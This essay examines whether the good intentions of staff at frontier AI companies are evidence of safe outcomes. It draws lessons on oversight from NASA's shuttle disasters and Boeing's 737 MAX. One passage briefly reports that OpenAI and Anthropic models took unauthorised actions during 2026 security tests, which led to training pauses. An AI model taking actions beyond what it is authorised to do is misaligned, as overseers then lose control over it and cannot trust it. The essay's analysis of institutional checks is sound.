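# Good intentions at AI companies and the institutions that check them

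## Why sincere motives are weak evidence of safe results

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In 2026 the group includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Many people who run or work at these companies believe AI could do enormous harm, up to human extinction, and some took their jobs to make that less likely. Outsiders see little of what happens inside the companies, so they often judge the people instead. Institutional oversight gives outsiders other evidence, through standing arrangements that let people other than those doing the work inspect it and sometimes stop it. How much can an outsider learn from good intentions about what a company will do, and what can oversight add?

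When people talk about a company's "values", they often conflate four separate things: what the staff want, what the leaders decide, what the organisation does, and what results. A researcher can want to hold back a dangerous model that the chief executive decides to release. Even if the chief executive decides to hold it back, an engineering team that is short of time can leave it on a badly secured server. And an organisation can do exactly what its leaders decided and still have an accident because nobody understood the model well enough.

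### The evidence that the concern is sincere

The broadest evidence is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of frontier AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

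The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the list of signatories on the day the letter was published, when it had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By September the television station KEYT reported nearly 1,400 signatories, though it described the letter as a call for regulation and a slowdown, which goes further than the text. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduced a tally by Andrew Trask that compared early signatures with LinkedIn headcounts and found that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic had signed, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. These shares are a minimum estimate of how many employees are worried, because someone who never saw the letter or disliked its wording may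 be just as worried as someone who signed.

A signature does not say how worried a person is, either. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate, and that it let people with quite different views of the risk sign the same page. Nor did signing cost most people much, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. (Nearly a quarter of the early signatories stayed anonymous all the same, so some may have seen a risk in it.)

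Acts that require more sacrifice are better evidence of motive. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, publicly resigned on 7 September 2026. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of the equity in his pay package would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from talking up Anthropic's valuation. Two senior colleagues who stayed backed much of what he wrote. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is one insider's impression, but it is consistent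 with the seniority of the letter's signatories.

Some critics think that talk of extinction is marketing for a product that sounds powerful. The AI researcher David Krueger rejected this in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee (published on openparliament.ca). He said that people had this worry decades ago, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, though executives sometimes exaggerate it to sell things. People with no product to sell also share it. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing extinction or something similarly bad. It seems safe to grant, then, that the concern is mostly sincere.

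### How good motives fail to reach outcomes

Max Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel, business-school professors who study why decent people do harm at work, hold in *Ethical Breakdowns* (2011) that most managers mean to run ethical organisations and that outright crooks are rare. Their best-known case is the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car whose fuel tank tended to leak and ignite in rear-end collisions. Ford's engineers found the weakness in crash tests before production, but the assembly line was ready and Volkswagen was competing hard, so the company went ahead. More than two dozen people died or were injured in Pinto fires before the recall.

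Leaders can act only on problems they know about. A Ford official told the magazine *Mother Jones* in 1977 that nobody took the fuel-tank problem to Lee Iacocca, the executive behind the car, because "that person would have been fired". This is only one official's account, but leaders can be left uninformed even when nobody has bad motives. If people suffer for reporting bad news, they report less of it, and a well-meaning leader decides without knowing the facts. Bazerman told the Harvard Gazette (2014) that in some failures "the organization isn't designed to see" the problem.

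Perhaps nobody at an AI company has the knowledge needed for safe results. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a reply to Coxon from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend). Hubinger thought that the company "is trying its best" but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

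Incentives affect everyone below the leader. In the 1990s the managers of Sears, Roebuck gave their car mechanics a sales target of $147 an hour, presumably to speed up repairs. The mechanics met it by overcharging and making unnecessary repairs, though nobody at the top had wanted fraud. The comparable pressures at AI companies are launch dates, benchmark scores and the share price. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was preparing one at more than $1 trillion. Staff who hold equity have a personal stake in how those listings go, whatever else they believe.

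A stake of that size also affects judgement, and Bazerman and Tenbrunsel describe two ways that sincere people can miss an ethical problem. In "ethical fading", people lose sight of the moral side of a decision because they have framed it as something else. Ford's executives compared the cost of a redesign with that of the likely lawsuits and lost lives, found the lawsuits cheaper, and probably thought they had made a business decision. In "motivated blindness", people fail to notice wrongdoing when noticing would harm their own interests. Before the 2008 crash, the big credit rating agencies gave top grades to poor mortgage securities while taking payment from the companies they rated. People in either state would honestly give a reassuring answer if asked about their motives, so that answer is weak evidence of safe results. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel argue that ethics programmes fail because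 they assume that "individuals recognize an ethical dilemma when it is presented to them" (quoted in Zasky, 2011, *Ethical Blind Spots*).

This evidence has limits. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel infer what Ford's executives were thinking ("we suspect", they write), and nobody has measured the size of these biases inside an AI company. But people who have worked at one describe something similar. William Saunders, who spent three years on safety teams at OpenAI, argues that people who have worked hard to build something and make it safe cannot be trusted to think critically about its dangers. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, praised his colleagues' sincerity in the resignation letter he made public in *Why I Left Anthropic*, and added that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

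Large organisations also divide work, which divides the sense of responsibility. Bazerman and colleagues gave people a story about a drug company with a barely profitable cancer drug. In one version the company raised the price from $3 to $9 a pill. In the other it sold the rights to a smaller firm, which raised the price to $15. Readers who saw only one version judged the company more harshly for raising the price itself, although patients paid more after the sale. Readers who saw both versions judged the sale more harshly. Different groups likewise train, test, secure and sell an AI model, and each can do its part in good conscience while nobody looks at the whole. The sense of responsibility can also weaken over time as small departures from the rules pile up without visible harm. Investigators found this pattern, known as normalisation of deviance, behind NASA's loss of the space shuttles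 Challenger and Columbia.

Competition can keep even a leader who understands all of this from slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both prefer that both slow down. Racing still looks better to each of them, because it avoids losing to a rival that races and wins against a rival that slows. Both therefore race, though both would have preferred a joint slowdown. Governments can reason the same way about each other. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury's response to talk of a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

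Good motives can make the race between AI companies worse. Saunders defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad because the world is better off if you win than if your rival does. The more sincerely a company's leaders believe that they are the careful ones, the stronger that argument looks to them. Marks gives this argument and commercial incentive as the two reasons developers carry on despite the risk, and Coxon described Anthropic's staff as acting on it, "locked in a race to get there first". The argument could be right. Saunders thinks that some companies would handle dangerous technology more responsibly than others, though he is unsure how much more. But several companies can each believe that they are the careful one, and they cannot all be right.

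Finally, the people who object tend to leave. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements since 2023, including Coxon's resignation and the July letter. Saunders recounts that when OpenAI was drafting its safety framework (a developer's published policy naming dangerous capabilities and what it will do when a model reaches them), he and several others argued against releasing models in the highest risk category. Many of them, perhaps all, have since left. He advises anyone who can no longer uphold their principles that leaving is the safest default. That may well be sound advice for an individual, but if everyone follows it, the company loses the people who would have objected. The staff who remain can be as sincere as before, because they believe staying is right.

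### How much sincerity is worth as evidence

A little arithmetic makes the point sharper. Evidence favours one conclusion over another only so far as it turns up more often when that conclusion is true. The rule, in terms of odds, is:

odds of safety after the evidence = odds before × (share of safe companies that show it ÷ share of accident companies that show it)

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the companies that stay safe employ sincere staff, and that 80% of those that have a serious accident do too. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90 ÷ 0.80 = 1.125. An outsider who gave a company a 50% chance of staying safe should raise that to about 53% on learning that its staff are sincere. One who started at 80% should move to about 82%.

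With the same invented numbers, a lack of sincerity is stronger evidence than sincerity is. Only 10% of safe companies lack it, against 20% of companies that have accidents, so its absence halves the odds that a company is safe and lowers the probability from 50% to 33%. Visible indifference to danger is therefore a fair reason for alarm.

Multiplying the odds by 1.125 for each of a thousand signatures would be valid only if each signature were independent evidence, but the signatories share employers, friends and arguments. No one knows the true percentages for AI companies, because there are too few companies and they are too young for anyone to measure them. The case for a ratio near one is that the mechanisms above affect sincere people, so companies full of sincere people will be common among those that have accidents.

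### When motives do matter

Motives matter most when people face a choice that no rule or market makes for them, such as whether to stop, disclose something, or accept a check that may work against their own interests. The first draft of OpenAI's safety framework did not say whether the company would release a model that it knew to be in the most dangerous category. Less conscientious staff might have let the draft pass, but Saunders and others spoke up, and the company committed not to release models rated High or Critical unless it could first reduce the risk. Saunders gives the company credit for that.

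A decision to pause training is harder to interpret. After their models took unauthorised actions during security tests in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated. Yet OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Leaders and staff can also disagree publicly. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival companies for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the same day that Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter.

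Choices like these are stronger evidence than statements because a careless company would seldom make them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of companies that stay safe let an outsider inspect them and publish the findings, but only 10% of companies headed for an accident do. The likelihood ratio is 3, so learning that a company allows this raises a 50% chance that it will stay safe to 75%. A good motive is most useful when it leads someone to set up a check that will still work after the motive weakens or that person leaves.

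### Three questions to ask of any check

The cases that follow involve three kinds of check. In an independent audit, an outside party with access to non-public information examines whether a company's claims are true and its practices meet a standard. A board of directors has legal authority over a company and can appoint and dismiss its chief executive. In whistleblowing, an insider discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger through a channel inside the company, to an authority or to the public. For each check, the useful questions are what information the people carrying it out can get, what they can compel others to do, and who can remove the check.

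| Check | What can it see? | What can it compel? | Who can remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Whatever the company, or a law, opens to the auditor | Often only a report, unless a law or contract attaches consequences | The company, where it chooses and pays the auditor |
| Board of directors | Mostly what executives bring to it, plus what it thinks to ask for | A great deal on paper, including a new chief executive | Shareholders, or whoever else appoints the directors |
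| Whistleblowing | Whatever the insider's own job exposes | Nothing directly, though it can move a regulator, a court or the press | The employer, by dismissal, where the law allows it |

The last column matters because checkers are prone to motivated blindness too. An auditor who depends on the company for next year's fee has a reason not to notice problems. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this dependence can distort pollution auditors' reports. Insiders face stronger pressure, because whistleblowing runs against a person's rational self-interest, as Bazerman points out in Harvard Magazine (2014). In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote in an open letter, which The Hill reported, that without effective government oversight of these companies, they were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to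 the public". They also wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking.

Bazerman and Tenbrunsel are wary of checks. They advise managers not to try "forcing" ethics through surveillance and sanctions, and they note that misconduct persisted even though large companies were spending about $1 million on compliance for every $1 billion of revenue. They prefer teaching people about their biases. But in the same article they report that knowing about a conflict of interest does not reliably weaken its effect, and they urge executives to remove such conflicts altogether. One way to do that is to hand the decision to someone who really is free of the conflict and really does decide.

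OpenAI's early safety framework, as Saunders describes it, gave its Safety Advisory Group too little authority and independence. The group would review the evidence on whether a model was safe enough to deploy, which gave it a good deal of information, but it could only advise, and the chief executive could override it. The company could also fire any employee in the group who disagreed.

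## NASA's Challenger and Columbia accidents

Safety staff at NASA, the US space agency, were in a similar position for most of the space shuttle's history. They could advise, but the programme they were checking funded them. NASA lost two shuttles, Challenger on 28 January 1986 and Columbia on 1 February 2003, and all seven people aboard each died. Investigators then published memos, test results and testimony in enough detail for outsiders to follow, flight by flight, how people who wanted to keep the crews safe came to accept the faults that caused the accidents.

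### How O-ring damage became acceptable

Each shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them from steel segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. Challenger was lost because hot gas destroyed the seals in a joint of its right booster. The Rogers Commission's official account, *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (June 1986), records that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

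The first warning came from a pressure test in 1977, four years before the shuttle flew. The booster joint opened under load, although the design analysis had predicted it would close, and an open joint could leave a gap that the backup ring didn't fill. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". His branch chief signed two memos objecting to the design, and investigators never found a reply.

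The shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, came back with 0.053 inches burned off a primary O-ring. Nobody raised this at the next flight's readiness review. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring could not be relied on and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver the following March, about a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

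When erosion returned in February 1984, the engineers estimated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber from an O-ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed. The margin was about 5%, but the engineers could now treat the erosion as predictable, and NASA kept flying. The preflight leak test caused some of the damage. Technicians pumped air into the joint to check the seals, and the air blew holes in the protective putty that later let hot gas reach the rings. NASA raised the test pressure anyway, because the putty could hide a leak at low pressure. At the nozzle joints, the share of flights with O-ring trouble rose from 12% to 56% after one increase and to 88% after the next.

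Erosion exceeded the limit in April 1985, when an O-ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and only the backup ring held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for six flights in a row. He reasoned that the leak test had missed a bad seal and that a higher test pressure would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the erosion analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was also suspect for the joints between segments.

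Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, warned his vice president that July of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a task force, whose members soon complained that nobody would help them. In December the company asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although it had no fix. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request, later told commission members that he did it "because I was asked to do it". NASA's system showed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy later called that entry an error.

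### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, in January 1985, and more soot had blown past a primary ring on that flight than on any other. Thiokol's engineers had an explanation for how cold could cause this. The joint opens within a fraction of a second of ignition, and the rubber has to spring outward to stay in contact with the metal, but cold rubber is stiff and springs back slowly. In a bench test, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the moving metal, a ring at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes.

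At 8.45 p.m. on 27 January the engineers presented this to NASA by telephone, and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger, and someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also leaked soot. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. The Rogers Commission later took testimony from nearly everyone who spoke on the call.

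Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation not to launch. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which they could not do. No one on the call told Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, or Jesse Moore, the headquarters official above him, about the dispute, although Mulloy telephoned Aldrich that night about the ships that would recover the boosters.

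NASA had the numbers that Boisjoly lacked in its files. That evening the managers had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings, where there is no pattern. Including the flights with undamaged rings reveals one, as the counts below show for the joints between segments. The counts come from the Commission's flight table and leave out one flight whose boosters sank.

| Flights before Challenger's last | O-rings at 63°F or colder | O-rings at 66°F or warmer |
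|---|---|---|
| All 23 with boosters to inspect | 4 of 4 damaged | 3 of 19 damaged |
| The 15 flown with the highest leak-test pressure | 4 of 4 damaged | 2 of 11 damaged |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. However, all the cold flights came after NASA raised the test pressure, which also caused damage. Counting only the flights after that change raises the chance to 1 in 91. That is still a good reason to wait for a warmer day, since Challenger's joint was at about 31°F.

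### Bad decisions or normal ones

The Rogers Commission called the decision to launch flawed and blamed it mostly on poor communication. Marshall tended to keep its problems to itself, and Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer". The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the commission also described "unrelenting pressure" for more flights while NASA cut back its safety programmes. *Power to Explore*, NASA's own history of the Marshall centre, summarises the verdict as a failure to prevent a predictable accident. On this account, well-intentioned senior officials could have saved the crew if they had known the facts. The launch director testified that he would not have launched had he known about the 53°F recommendation.

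Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, went through the same records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), expecting to find that managers had knowingly risked lives. She concluded that they had mostly followed the rules and believed the shuttle was safe to fly. Each time damage appeared, engineers studied it, found a safety margin, wrote down their reasons and flew again, then treated the safe return as evidence that their reasons were good. Vaughan called this series of small steps the normalisation of deviance. She added that layers of management unintentionally hid the trend. For example, the analysis after the cold flight of January 1985 filled 18 pages at Marshall but only one chart at headquarters, which left out temperature. On the night before the launch, managers wanted Boisjoly to support his claim with numbers consistent with past flights, as they required for every engineering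 claim, and he could not.

One fact in the Rogers Commission's report supports Vaughan. Headquarters received a full briefing on the erosion in August 1985, which the Commission judged detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. The flights continued, so informing senior management was not enough to stop them. But "followed the rules" is too generous in places, because NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's office, and it did not. Nor had everyone come to see the damage as normal. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan attributed to culture what was due to power, since engineers had seen the danger and managers had overruled them. Normalisation probably explains why the managers were confident when the call began, but the customer's displeasure and the reversed burden of proof seem to better explain why they stayed confident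 after two hours of argument.

### Foam strikes on Columbia

The shuttle's external fuel tank was coated in insulating foam, and the design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight, including the first, in 1981, after which NASA replaced more than 300 heat-shield tiles. The largest pieces came from a foam ramp near the strut that joined the tank to the shuttle. That ramp lost foam on at least 7 of the 72 flights with usable pictures. After the first such loss, in 1983, managers closed the problem because workers had repaired the tiles, without requiring anyone to stop the foam from coming off. By 1992, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another said it was not a safety issue.

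In October 2002, a piece of foam about a foot long broke off a ramp on the shuttle's fuel tank and dented a booster. NASA's photo analysts wanted the loss classed as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required someone to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers had used that label for every earlier ramp loss they knew of, but this time they declined. They set a deadline for explaining the loss, which eventually slipped past the next two flights. The Board linked the decision to keep flying to production pressure (the influence of schedules, budgets and rivals on safety decisions), in this case a date for finishing part of the International Space Station.

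Foam struck Columbia's left wing during its launch on 16 January 2003, and engineers wanted pictures from spy satellites to assess the damage. CBS News counted three requests, one of which NASA withdrew. The New York Times (2003) reported that a NASA official also turned down an Air Force agency's offer of help. *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (Harwood, 2003) reports that Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, said no formal request ever reached her. She had heard that somebody might want pictures, and she said that when she asked who it was at a meeting on 22 January, nobody spoke up.

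Ham and the engineers may both have been telling the truth. Under standing procedures, the engineers analysing the strike should have become a "Tiger Team", which has a defined role in a mission, but a NASA case study (2011) notes that they never did. The Board thought their weak connection to Ham's team was the main reason communication was so poor. It was harder on the managers. It thought they had decided that the strike was a maintenance matter before any analysis began, and had spent at least as much effort on whether people had followed procedure as on why anyone would want a picture. Furniss reported that the Board's chairman told Congress nobody knew whether pictures would have saved the crew. The Board's final report describes a rescue or repair that might have worked.

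In Vaughan's view, experts gradually "defined risk away" before both accidents, over years when somebody could have intervened. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed, but that isn't independent support, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of its report that compares the accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history.

### Why the Board wanted an independent technical authority

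The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident" as the foam. By culture, it meant the assumptions people bring to their work, which at NASA included a habit of treating past success as proof of safety. The Board did not think telling people to care more would change this. NASA's managers told the Board that any employee could stop work at the first sign of a problem, but investigators found that this description "did not reflect reality".

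Much of the Board's explanation concerns money. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission asked for a safety office independent of the shuttle programme. NASA created one at headquarters but did not give it direct authority, and safety staff at the field centres still drew most of their funds from the activities they oversaw. Congress's auditors criticised this in 1990, and an expert review in 1999 again found the safety organisation too dependent. In 2003 programmes were still "buying" safety work from the centres, which meant they paid the people who checked them. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and headquarters on safety at the same time, and was expected to give an independent view of his own work. In meetings, the safety staff usually had less information and fewer analysts than the people they faced.

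The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical requirements and decide on any waiver, with its own funds and no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under such a rule, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint. The Board took the idea from organisations with good records. In the US Navy's submarine safety programme, managers cannot relax a requirement without approval from the people responsible for it. In the Navy's nuclear reactor programme, leaders must look for objections themselves if nobody dissents.

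The safety records the Board cited are impressive, but they are weaker evidence for independent checking than it implied. The Navy had run reactors for 5,500 reactor-years without an accident, but even if the true risk were 1 in 1,800 per reactor per year, the chance of a record that clean would be about one in twenty. The Board also cited Air Force rockets, which an outside body, the Aerospace Corporation, certifies before launch. They failed 2.9% of the time, against 14.6% for commercial rockets. The shuttle, with its compromised safety staff, had lost 2 flights in 113, or 1.8%. Because these are different machines, nobody can separate the effect of the checking from the effect of the engineering. NASA later set up a technical authority and flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but even at the old loss rate, the chance of that was about two in three.

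### Can an organisation be good enough?

The Board drew on two schools of research that disagree about how far better organisation can help. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) is the pessimistic one. Some systems are complex, in the sense that their parts affect each other in ways nobody foresees, and also tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads faster than people can respond. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties small failures will sooner or later combine into a disaster, however careful the staff. The best evidence is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open while a control-room light suggested that it had closed, and operators who thought the reactor had too much water cut back its emergency cooling. Extra safety devices can make things worse because they add complexity, much as the shuttle's leak test opened a path for hot gas.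 (Perrow did not count Challenger as a normal accident, since a part failed in a way that engineers had predicted.)

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that had fewer accidents than expected, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations. The organisations trained constantly, duplicated their checks and rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most, and on a carrier a junior sailor could stop a landing. The weakness of this research is that they picked organisations with good records and could not tell how much of each record was luck.

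Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The arsenal looked like a hard case for Perrow's theory because decades had passed without an accidental nuclear explosion or war. If the high-reliability researchers were right, Sagan reasoned, the archives should show backups catching errors and commanders learning from them, but he found a good deal of the opposite. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder on a fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. A wiring fault at an airfield in Wisconsin triggered the signal for war instead, and pilots were taxiing nuclear-armed fighters when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar it was monitoring in Greenland. Had it hit the radar, commanders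 could have mistaken the loss of contact for a Soviet attack.

Sagan judged that Perrow's theory fitted better, and added that military units often played down near misses to protect themselves. La Porte replied that his group had never claimed that good organisation could prevent all accidents. A defender can also point out that all these incidents ended safely, perhaps because something in the system worked. Sagan's evidence at least shows that a clean record can depend heavily on luck.

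Good motives play a different role in each theory. For the Berkeley researchers, leaders who care about safety are essential, because someone has to pay for training and spare capacity and thank people who bring bad news. In Perrow's theory, care cannot make a complex, tightly coupled system safe, so conscience matters mainly in deciding whether to build it. According to Sagan's findings, people who dread an accident may still hide a near miss that would embarrass them. The Board took its picture of a healthy culture from the Berkeley work and its warning against adding more and more safeguards from Perrow.

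### Hindsight and the choice of failures

NASA's managers did not know which warnings would matter, as readers of these files now do. By 2003 NASA was tracking 5,396 shuttle hazards, with 4,222 in its most critical class, and foam had come off on most flights without killing anyone. The headquarters official who signed the 1983 waiver remembered the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme. The officials who said they would have stopped the Challenger launch made that claim after seven people had died. The same caution about hindsight applies to the warnings that OpenAI missed in its July 2026 security incident. But not all criticism of NASA's managers relies on hindsight. Boisjoly objected before the Challenger launch, and engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing while its crew was alive.

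The choice of cases is a bigger problem. On the eve of Challenger's launch, NASA's managers looked only at flights with damage and missed the effect of cold. Someone who studies only disasters can make the same mistake, because organisations that normalise faults without a disaster are rarely investigated in depth. Between the two accidents, NASA flew 87 missions in a row without losing a shuttle, even though its safety staff depended on the programme. Challenger and Columbia are good evidence that sincere and skilled people can drift into disaster, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Columbia is the more informative case, because reviews in 1990 and 1999 had criticised the safety staff's dependence before the second accident.

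## Boeing's 737 MAX and the duties of a board

Boeing's directors had far more power than NASA's safety staff, and in December 2019 they dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. By then two of the company's new 737 MAX airliners had crashed, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors, and the shareholders' lawyers obtained board minutes and emails that outsiders rarely see. These documents suggest that the directors had hardly discussed whether the plane was safe.

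### How a cheaper redesign led to two crashes

In 2011 Boeing's rival Airbus was winning large orders for a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing responded by putting new engines on the 737, which first flew in 1967, instead of designing a new plane. *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, counts the MAX as the twelfth derivative of the original. A derivative is cheaper to launch because the regulator mainly reviews what has changed, and pilots of the older model need little retraining. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator training.

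The new engines were bigger and sat further forward, which tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that turned the horizontal tail to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down in ordinary flight, and push again after the pilots had corrected it.

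Boeing's engineers thought pilots could manage an unintended activation of MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, because they assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found no evidence that Boeing told the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about this result. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, 13 minutes after takeoff, with 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, six minutes after takeoff, with 157 people aboard, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, a bad sensor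 reading had activated MCAS.

Nothing suggests that anyone at Boeing expected a crash. The documents show people protecting a schedule and a sales promise. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that if they presented MCAS as new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact", so they agreed to describe it outside the company as part of an older system. Boeing later persuaded the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The Lion Air crash also had causes other than Boeing's design. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor. A day earlier, a different crew had the same fault in the same plane and landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit.

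### Certification by the company's own employees

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it delegates some of the work. Under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the company picked employees to review designs for the FAA. They stayed on Boeing's payroll and answered to Boeing managers. One of them agreed to the 2013 plan for describing MCAS. In a 2016 internal survey that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained, 39% of these employees who responded reported possible undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they complained. NASA's programmes had also paid the people who checked them.

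Delegation has a practical defence. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary judged in January 2020 that the system was sound and worth keeping. The House report was written by the Democratic majority's staff, but even its critics would have trouble disputing some of the details. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, so independence from the company would not have been enough.

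In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer chose for this work. It also commissioned a panel of outside experts to examine Boeing's safety culture.

### What the directors heard

In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes about US companies, let the shareholders' suit against Boeing's directors proceed. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) addressed only whether the complaint was strong enough to continue, so Zurn had to draw reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour. On that reading, no board committee was directly responsible for airplane safety, the board did not discuss safety regularly, and no rule required management to report on it. Executives raised the subject when they chose to, and mostly passed on good news. Employees had no channel for taking safety complaints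 to the directors.

One such employee was Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX. In June 2018 he urged the head of the 737 programme to pause production because tired workers were making mistakes, and wrote that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". Boeing did not pause production, and Pierson wrote to Muilenburg after the first crash and to the board in February 2019, less than a month before the second. His complaint was about workmanship, and investigators did not trace either crash to it. But a board would want to hear such a warning, and this one reached Boeing's board only after Pierson had pressed it himself for eight months.

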